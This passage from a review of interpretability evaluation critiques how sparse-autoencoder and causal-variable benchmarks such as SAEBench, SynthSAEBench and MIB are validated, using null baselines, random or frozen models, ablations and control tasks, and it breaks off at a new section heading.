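Ranking the same SAEs with different tests can show how much SAEBench's rankings depend on its choice of tests. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is an alternative that doesn't need a language model as a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories that describe the same subject in opposite ways, such as a tireless supercomputer and a device that can't add two numbers.

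For each pair, the evaluator averages every latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists of values, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrast score $C$ is the largest difference between the lists for any latent. The independence score $I$ is the largest difference between $V_1 + V_2$ and its average over all pairs, so it is high when some latent responds unusually to this subject. The final score is

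$$C + I - \alpha S$$

where $S$ is the SAE's sparsity term, which apparently rises with the number of active latents, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

Gulko and colleagues compared the result with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. Without the penalty, the rank correlation was 0.55. They then tried several values of $\alpha$ to maximise the agreement, and the best, 0.25, raised the correlation to 0.71. At that value, the two benchmarks ordered 77 per cent of pairs of SAEs the same way, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings.

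The agreement of 0.71 is probably a little too high because they tuned $\alpha$ on the same SAEs they used to report it. The exaggeration should be small, since they tuned only one number. A more serious problem is that sparser SAEs often do better on SAEBench's interpretability metric, so adding a penalty for active latents could make the two scores agree only because both vary with L0. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would rule this out.

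The comparison also covers only one of SAEBench's eight metrics, so CE-Bench gives moderate support to SAEBench's scores on that metric alone. It leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, the most successful architecture in SAEBench, because Gulko and colleagues had no reference scores for them. Among the six architectures they tested, TopK and P-anneal scored as the most interpretable, although P-anneal ranks near the bottom on reconstruction in SAEBench.

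## Scores earned without the ability being measured

A method's lead can hold across every seed and every reasonable choice of tasks and still come from a shortcut. NLP researchers found a clear case in natural language inference by testing a system that could not have the ability being measured and seeing how well it scored. Others have since tried the same test on SAEBench, with mixed results.

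### Answering after reading half the question

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) found that workers followed common habits when writing sentences to go with a premise. To write something that must be true, they often dropped a detail such as gender or number. To write something that might be true they added a purpose, and to write something false they added a negation. For example, one premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is that at least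 three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them.

Such habits leave annotation artifacts, accidental regularities in a dataset that let a system find the right label without the intended ability. Gururangan and colleagues measured their effect by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so without artifacts the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34 per cent of the time on SNLI and 35 per cent on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. The classifier was right about 67 per cent of the time on SNLI and 53 per cent on MultiNLI.

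In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. They recommend comparing every new model with a version of itself given only the hypothesis.

A hypothesis-only model serves as a null baseline because it sees only one of the two sentences and so cannot relate them. If it scores 67 per cent and a model given both sentences scores 90, at most the last 23 points are evidence that the second model can relate the sentences. Even some of those points may come from shortcuts, because a stronger model may also be better at finding them.

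Some shortcuts in natural language inference use both the premise and the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three. A model might predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise, and so wrongly predict that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" entails "the judge thanked the lawyer". It might predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "the cook beside the waiter laughed" and "the waiter laughed". Or it might do so whenever the hypothesis is a complete phrase in the premise, as with "if the train is late, we will leave" and "the train is late". These rules usually give the right answer on ordinary test sets, but they fail on many examples in HANS, a test set the paper introduces. Models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, which was then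 state of the art.

### What a null baseline can prove

A hypothesis-only model could not have found those three shortcuts. Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, use synthetic and real data to show that such baselines can miss shortcuts. In SNLI, the hypothesis that a boy is crying appears with more than one label, so the hypothesis alone does little to predict the label. But in their examples, a hypothesis about crying is a contradiction whenever the premise mentions a camera, presumably because people smile for photographs. A system could learn that rule without understanding either sentence, and a baseline given only one of them would miss it.

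A null baseline that scores well proves that a shortcut exists, but one that scores badly rules out only the shortcuts it could use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high null score does not prove that serious models take the shortcut. To find out, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

Newer benchmarks have the same fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a system must find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the attempt could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures. In the rest, the step is labelled by convention, almost always as the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step almost always matches the label. On the failures with a verified step,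 rules based on position do little better than chance. SAEBench also lacks true labels and uses human categories instead.

### Shortcuts in SAEBench's probing data

At least one of SAEBench's probing datasets has an artifact that its designers knew about. The programming-language tasks use code files from GitHub, many of which begin with a copyright licence. Karvonen and colleagues, following earlier work, skip the first 150 characters of each file in what they call a "crude attempt to avoid license headers".

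SAEBench uses at most the first 128 tokens of each text, roughly 400 to 600 characters. The widely used MIT licence is about 1,000 characters long, so if a file starts with the full licence, the part SAEBench uses could be entirely licence text. A latent that responds to legal boilerplate in one style of comment might then look like a detector for a programming language.

The biographies and product reviews contain subtler cues. If biographies of nurses use "she" more often than other biographies do, a latent that responds to female pronouns partly detects nurses. A review of a musical instrument probably contains the word "guitar". That word is less clearly an artifact than "not" is in SNLI, because the words of a review are legitimate evidence of its subject. But a researcher who labels a latent "musical instruments" because of its probing score may be wrong about what it responds to.

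A result that Karvonen and colleagues report for another purpose suggests how much the words alone reveal. They trained probes on the full activation vectors of Pythia-1B, a larger relative of Pythia-160M, and on those of the same network before training, when its weights were random. The probes were 94 per cent accurate on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. The random network had learned nothing about professions or products, so its 84 per cent must come from information in the input words, which random weights scramble but do not erase. If guessing gives 50 per cent, the random network has about three quarters of the trained model's advantage over guessing.

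This is the closest thing SAEBench has to a hypothesis-only test, and it suggests that the tasks require little understanding. Such shortcuts need not change the ranking of SAEs, since all are tested on the same texts, but they could favour an SAE whose latents respond to individual words over one whose latents respond to broader concepts.

### SAEs with frozen parts

A score can also fail to depend on what an SAE has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs in which one part had to stay at or near random values. They compared three such baselines with ordinary SAEs:

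- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that each latent responds to stays random, while its activation threshold and its dictionary direction can change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

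Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests editing one fact without disturbing others. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training seeds. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input, where 1 is perfect.

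| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline achieved all the headline scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.66 on probing. Choosing the best of several baselines for each metric makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is, just as companies looked stronger on Chatbot Arena by publishing the best of many versions.

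Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, even with only three seeds each. They describe the other 19 of the 60 comparisons as roughly a quarter, but they are nearly a third. The soft-frozen decoder did best, as it was never significantly worse than the trained SAE on RAVEL.

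The gaps between the trained SAE and the frozen baselines look smaller than they are because a method without the ability would still score well above zero on both tests. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, and Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma by probing entries of the activation vector with no SAE. Two of the three frozen baselines also score about 0.65. On RAVEL, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never alter the intended fact and would always preserve the others. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, and the frozen decoder 0.05 above. Across the higher L0 settings, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL and the trained SAE 0.72 to 0.74.

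At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, everything tested, including the trained SAEs, scores between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL. These near-ties show that the test barely works there, so they provide little evidence about whether the SAEs learned anything.

The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of passages that did and did not activate each latent, so guessing would score about 0.5. The soft-frozen SAE came within a few points of the trained one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

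### How random the best baseline is

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Take a latent with random starting direction $w_0$ and a feature with direction $y$ at right angles to it. Training is free to move the latent to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,y$$

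This vector has length 1 because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with $w_0$, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the feature, about thirty times the typical chance value. The SAE has 73,728 latents, and the one that happened to start closest to the feature could reach a similarity of about 0.67.

Several latents can do better together. If five of them each tilt towards the same feature and their random parts are unrelated, the random parts partly cancel in the sum. The cosine similarity between the sum and the feature is

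$$\frac{5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(5 \times 0.6)^2 + 5 \times 0.8^2}} \approx 0.86$$

RAVEL lets the evaluator learn which latents to transfer, and the number can be large, so it can take advantage of such groups.

Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that success by chance is practically impossible. They calculate that the probability that an arbitrary feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This calculation covers only very close matches and doesn't rule out a partial match of 0.6, which is available for every feature.

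One tighter limit required each latent to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can then reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it, yet the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.55, so a little freedom to move raises the score substantially. A dictionary can therefore do well on RAVEL even when none of its directions is close to a feature.

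The soft-frozen baseline may resemble an ordinary SAE that stopped training early more than it resembles a random SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of its training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions were still close to their random starting points, but its explained variance was already 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end of training.

The fully frozen decoder has a different weakness as a null baseline. Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and this baseline's encoder is still trained without constraint. Freezing the encoder is the fairer test for these two metrics, and it lowers scores more.

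Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone with a new architecture train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap for each metric. That would be useful, provided readers compare the new SAE with each baseline separately.

### Untrained models and shuffled dictionaries

Another kind of null baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If an SAE's latents score as equally interpretable when the network has learned nothing, the score can't be evidence that the SAE has found concepts the model learned.

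Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version, training TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on the same layer of the untrained network. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Heap and colleagues' use of another scoring method may partly explain why they saw a different pattern.

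On TPP, the SAEs from the random network scored better than those from the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a flaw, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the random network's SAEs scored higher. A probe that starts at 84 per cent can lose less accuracy than one that starts at 94, so the random network should have been at a disadvantage. Its SAEs may have scored higher because probes on a random network rely on a few telltale words, such as "dental", and a small group of latents represents those words.

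Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, includes two cruder baselines. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active at the right times but paired with another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and set its threshold to match the real one's L0. The table averages three runs of each evaluation on a reduced set of tasks.

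| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not change its scores on sparse probing or automated interpretability, because neither metric uses the decoder. A high score on these two metrics is therefore no evidence that the dictionary directions are right. Normal training would not produce an SAE with a shuffled decoder, so people are unlikely to exploit this gap.

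The random SAE's 0.744 on probing is about two thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. Its 0.694 on automated interpretability is probably not evidence that its latents are interpretable. In SAEBench's version of the test, 10 of the 14 passages are random ones that usually don't activate the latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

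RAVEL, SCR and TPP all detect both bad SAEs, but this is an easy test. The SAEs' RAVEL scores of 0.29 are well below the 0.5 that no intervention would score, which suggests these SAEs damaged the model's answers in general. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs are more demanding baselines because the rest of the SAE adapted to the frozen part during training.

The circuit track of MIB seems less vulnerable to this problem, since a random circuit scored far below those found by edge attribution patching on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5. The causal variable track is more vulnerable because its featurizers are flexible.

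### Scores that fall during training

A null baseline tests whether a metric gives a terrible SAE a low score, but researchers also need the metric to give a slightly better SAE a higher one. Since more training should generally improve an SAE, Chanin tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. Most metrics rose, but SCR and TPP, measured with 500 latents switched off, both fell, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

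The results are less clear when the evaluator switches off fewer latents. TPP fell for all four SAEs at 50 or more latents but rose for all four at 10 or fewer. At 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These are large changes for a score that was 0.17 to 0.29 on the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Chanin treats a falling score as a sign of a bad metric, but the score could also be correctly measuring something that gets worse. As an SAE trains, a broad latent for gender may split into many narrow ones, so that switching off ten of them would remove less of the concept. At the 10-latent setting, SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, whose design discourages such splitting. The training curves alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

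### A synthetic model with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, supply the missing answer key by inventing the features. Their standard model has 16,384 of them, each a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. Every artificial activation vector is a weighted sum of the few that are present, plus a constant offset:

$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

The weight $c_i$ is zero when feature $i$ is absent. About 34 features are present at a time, and some appear far more often than others. Most belong to hierarchies in which a feature can appear only with its parent, as "golden retriever" can appear only with "dog". Two children of the same parent never appear together. Other features tend to occur together. The SAE receives only the vectors $x$. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the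 model has features.

Two scores compare the SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true feature, chooses the pairs to make the total match as close as possible, and averages their cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

F1 measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present), and a perfect score is 1.

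The Matryoshka SAE came first on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88, although its reconstruction was poor. It showed the same pattern on SAEBench, which supports the claim that its lead on labelled concepts is real.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but scored badly on both MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions holding the features, so that the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors better but recovered the features less well. They had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. This is the closest parallel in SAE research to an annotation artifact, and it affects reconstruction, the field's traditional measure of quality.

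### Comparing the metrics with the truth

The audit uses this synthetic model to check SAEBench's metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five architectures at seven levels of L0 each, and wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. One probing task, for example, is to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. He also built a perfect SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly match the 4,096 most frequent features. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC over the 35 trained SAEs.

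| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores match the ground truth fairly well, but they barely separate the best SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores with 10 latents have no relation to MCC. Their correlations were higher in a control test on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to learn, where a good metric should show no relation.

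SCR with 10 latents correlates with ground truth about as well as single-latent probing, which is better than Chanin's advice to abandon it might suggest. But at that setting it ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, probably because the evaluator has to switch off ten latents even if the unwanted concept occupies only one. In a perfect dictionary, the other nine are unrelated features, and some of them may help with the task. The penalty would grow with the number of latents switched off, which fits the negative correlations at 100 and 500.

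Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, and he concludes that the metric is fragile. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, though, so these rank correlations are very imprecise. The failure on the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against SCR.

### From synthetic features to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. The synthetic model stores every feature as a direction, which is the assumption SAEs are built on, so an architecture that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real language model. Likewise, a metric that gives a perfect dictionary a low score there is very unlikely to be reliable on a real model. Success is much weaker evidence, because real models may represent some concepts in other ways, and nobody knows how many features they have or how strongly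 those features overlap.

These unknown settings can change the result. In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of four architectures recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The typical feature in that test has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. The figure in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The low recovery may therefore be partly due to unrealistic crowding.

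Even on SynthSAEBench, the two teams rank architectures differently. Korznikov and colleagues tested four at an L0 of 20 and found that TopK had the highest feature recovery (0.64) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first of five, but did not include TopK. The teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. With an answer key, researchers can determine how well a particular SAE did, but the ranking of architectures can still depend on how each team trained them.

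This test can't evaluate automated interpretability or RAVEL, because synthetic features have no meaning for a judge to describe and come with no language model whose answers an evaluator could edit. The evidence on those two metrics comes from null baselines, which can expose a shortcut but can't show that a high score reflects the ability being measured.

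## Gains reported without a reason

A higher score can hold up across seeds, tasks and null baselines while nobody knows what produced it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists this among four common faults in the field's papers. Typically, researchers change several parts of a method at once, report that the new version wins, and never test the changes separately. Sometimes only one change produced the gain, but readers copy all of them. Without those tests, the paper also seems to contain more work than it does.

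Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers encourage this by rewarding technical novelty. A complicated new design looks more novel than cleaner data or a longer search for good settings, even if the data or the search produced the whole gain.

A paper can also give a reason without testing it. "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" gives the example of batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales a network's activations during training. The paper that introduced it credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of those activations as training proceeds, but never specified how to measure the drift. Later papers repeated the explanation as fact, although some research suggests it is wrong.

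### What an ablation can establish

The usual remedy is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure the score again. If the score falls by more than it varies between training seeds, the part contributed to the score, at least in combination with the other parts.

That qualification matters because parts can interact. Suppose a basic method scores 60, adding either part A or part B raises the score to 68, and adding both raises it to 69. Removing either part from the full method lowers the score by only one point, so an ablation table would make both parts look unimportant, though together they add nine points. Now suppose that each part is useless without the other and that the full method again scores 69. Removing either part now lowers the score by nine points, so the table would seem to credit the two parts with 18 points when together they add nine.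 Testing every combination would reveal both problems, but a method with $n$ optional parts has $2^n$ combinations.

Even a complete set of ablations shows only which part of a method matters, not why. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and point to robustness checks and close study of errors as other ways to understand it. A good explanation should also predict something besides the gain it was invented to explain, such as a task where the gain should disappear.

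### When the product is an explanation

A translation system that improves for unknown reasons still translates better. An unexplained gain is a bigger problem for an interpretability method, because the method's output is a claim about a model. For example, a featurizer in MIB's causal variable track is in effect a claim that certain coordinates of a hidden vector encode which country a city is in.

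A new featurizer might score higher because it is better at finding where the model stores the country. The gain would then support the claim that the featurizer has found that location. But the featurizer might instead have learned to work out the country from the city and feed the answer to the model, in which case the higher score would make a false claim more convincing. So with these methods, if we don't know why a score rose, we may not know whether the method improved.

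The problem is smaller for someone who only wants to change a model's answer, say from France to Japan, without disturbing anything else. They may not care whether the model itself uses the coordinates.

### Two additions to distributed alignment search

The 2025 MIB competition produced one such case. The only team in the causal variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two extensions of DAS, which learns a rotation of the hidden vector. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, describe both extensions.

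The "non-linear" entry adds a small neural network to the step that mixes the features:

$$z = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x) \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d z)$$

$W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A rotation can only combine coordinates in fixed proportions, whereas this network lets the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another. The "orthogonal" entry drops the network and passes the features through tanh alone.

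The table gives their accuracies on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three rows come from RAVEL, the test of editing one fact about a city.

| Variable | DAS (%) | Orthogonal (%) | Non-linear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the correct option | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
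| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains on RAVEL are large and appear at the best layer as well as in the average, so they don't come only from layers where the model has no such variable. They have at least three possible explanations. The team may have trained its entries more carefully than the benchmark's DAS. The extra flexibility may have let the featurizers compute the variables themselves. Or the model may store these facts in a form that a rotation can't separate.

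### A map flexible enough to fit anything

The second possibility worries the organisers most because of a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). If the featurizer, which the paper calls an alignment map, can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network that performs the same task.

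The central assumption is that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector. Each vector then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table, setting the chosen coordinates to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. The map also has to work in reverse, turning swapped coordinates back into a hidden vector. It can send each combination to a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. This needs a second assumption, that for each possible answer, every layer has some vector that leads to it. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

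An unrestricted map can make the interventions succeed perfectly whether or not the network follows the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence that it does. DAS avoids this problem because it uses a rotation, which is far too rigid to produce such a map. But using a rotation assumes that the model stores concepts as directions, which may be wrong for some concepts.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and gradient descent may be unable to find one in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one using reversible neural networks of various sizes. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names.

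With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy was near-perfect on the 410-million-parameter model throughout training and even before it, when the weights were random. The model learned the task only from about step 3,000. The two smallest models never learned it, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too, and perfectly when their weights were random.

Simpler maps gave more informative results. One-layer and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only as the model's training advanced, and a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. They call the choice of map a dilemma because a linear map may miss concepts that the model stores in other ways, a flexible one may find concepts that aren't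 there, and no principle determines how much flexibility to allow.

Flexible maps still have limits. On a smaller problem about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every type of map, apparently because even the most flexible one was too small. The maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured the model's own variable for word order should have worked with any names.

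### Random labels as a control

Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, the classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe reveals what the activations encode or has only learned the task. They tested this with a control task, which keeps the words and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels at random.

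For part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random type and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always count as type 17. Nothing about grammar helps with this, and the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

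$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while the other two probes add a hidden layer.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
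| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is marginally the most accurate, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its extra tenth of a point is poor evidence about ELMo. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

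When a probe has low selectivity, researchers can't tell whether it relied on the property or on something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, explains. The activations may still contain the property. The control also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a prompt-based probe that other tests had found to be highly selective. It scored 74 per cent on random labels, which by Hewitt and Liang's measure would make it the least selective of the probes compared. The measure assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. The paper questions this assumption because a model's activations can make some labellings easier to memorise than others.

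MIB's RAVEL task closely resembles a control task, because a city determines its country and continent just as a word determines its random label. A control for RAVEL would assign every city a random country and train the featurizer to make the model produce it. If Tokyo were assigned Brazil, copying the "country" coordinates from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Brazil. A featurizer that memorises cities could succeed at this, but one that only finds the model's own information should fail.

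### Controls on ordinary DAS

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a researcher's blog post, reports similar controls on DAS without the non-linear additions. It repeats an experiment on BERT in which the algorithm has one variable for negation and another for the relation between two key words. DAS reached an accuracy of 0.95 on the trained model with the best of three seeds, but at most 0.39 on a BERT with random weights, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

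This is reassuring, although a score that far below chance suggests the random network gave nearly the same answer whatever the intervention. The test may show only that a rotation can't steer such a network.

The post also shuffled the target answers for the trained model, and accuracy fell to 0.51. This drop is weak evidence because the shuffling gave each pair of sentences an unrelated answer, so no method could have predicted the answers for new pairs. Hewitt and Liang's random labels, by contrast, follow a rule that a probe can memorise and reuse. The training loss is better evidence. It fell to 77 with the real answers but only to 680 with the shuffled ones, so the rotation could not fit arbitrary answers even on its training examples.

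Arad and colleagues report no random-model or random-label results for the two competition entries. They say more controls are needed to ensure that a featurizer isolates a concept in the model instead of learning the concept itself. MIB already has one safeguard that Sutter and colleagues' experiment suggests would work. Its private test sentences for indirect object identification use names that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. But the team did not enter that task. The team's gains were largest on RAVEL, the only task for which the organisers list a single test set instead of separate public and private ones.

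### Which reason fits the gains on RAVEL

The results suggest that flexibility alone does not explain all the gains. The non-linear entry's network makes it much more flexible than the orthogonal entry, but their averages on RAVEL differ by at most one point. The orthogonal entry also gained nothing on the carried digit, despite 34,400 training examples. A featurizer that could fit any variable should have fitted that one. The orthogonal featurizer could still have memorised facts about cities, which is easier than memorising sums.

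Another reason to doubt the flexibility explanation is that, according to Arad and colleagues, the team used the extra network only during training. If so, the benchmark scored the featurizer without it, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem has much less bearing on the result. It is unclear from the description whether the tanh was also removed. If nothing non-linear remained, the entries were rotations like those of ordinary DAS, and their success would mean that good rotations existed but the standard training had failed to find them.

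Better training in some form seems the most plausible explanation for the gains, since it explains why two entries of such different complexity did equally well. That would be a useful finding about how to train DAS, but it would not be evidence about non-linear storage in Llama. The organisers also credit "low-dimensional and non-linear projections", which suggests that the number of swapped coordinates also changed. Running DAS with the same number of coordinates and the same training settings, but no tanh, would directly test whether the non-linearity contributed to the gains.

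The third reason, real non-linear structure, also fits the pattern. A city's country, continent and language are closely related and may be hard to separate with a rotation, whereas the carry is a single yes-or-no variable that a curved map might not help isolate. But this explanation came after the results. It would be more convincing if the featurizers also worked on cities absent from the training data and failed on a random network.

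A later paper, *From Directions to Regions* (2026), uses a comparison that rules out some explanations for its gain. It introduces MFA, which divides the space of activations into regions and gives each its own small set of directions. The paper tests MFA on MIB by selecting its components with the same learned mask that the benchmark applies to SAE latents. MFA beat both SAEs and PCA on RAVEL by 3 to 16 points. Since the selection step was the same, the gain must come from the components available for selection. This doesn't show that regions are the reason, because the sets of components can also differ in size and training. The paper also describes its results inconsistently, stating in one place that MFA surpasses supervised methods and in another that it is often competitive with them.

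### Why the best circuit methods won

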